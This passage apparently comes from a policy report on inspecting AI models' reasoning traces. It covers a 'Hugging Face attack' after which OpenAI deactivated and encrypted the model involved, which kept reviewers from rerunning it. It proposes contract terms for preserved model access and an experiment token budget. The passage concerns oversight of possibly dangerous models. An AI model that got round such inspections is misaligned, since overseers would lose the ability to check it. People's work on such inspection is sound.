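To test for such an influence, reviewers have to repeat the question with and without it, on the same model version and settings. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Taking a dangerous model out of service is reasonable, but an inspection contract should require the vendor to keep a secure way to run it until the reviewers have finished.

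The contract should also give reviewers an allowance for experiments. Running 20 cases 100 times in each of two conditions would need 4,000 requests, or about 12 million reasoning tokens at 3,000 per trace. On their last visit, Wijk and colleagues could use up to 400 million tokens a minute, so computing capacity is unlikely to be a good reason for a vendor to refuse. Tests that alter the trace would need the separate test interface, which the vendor could run on the same terminal where the reviewers read traces.
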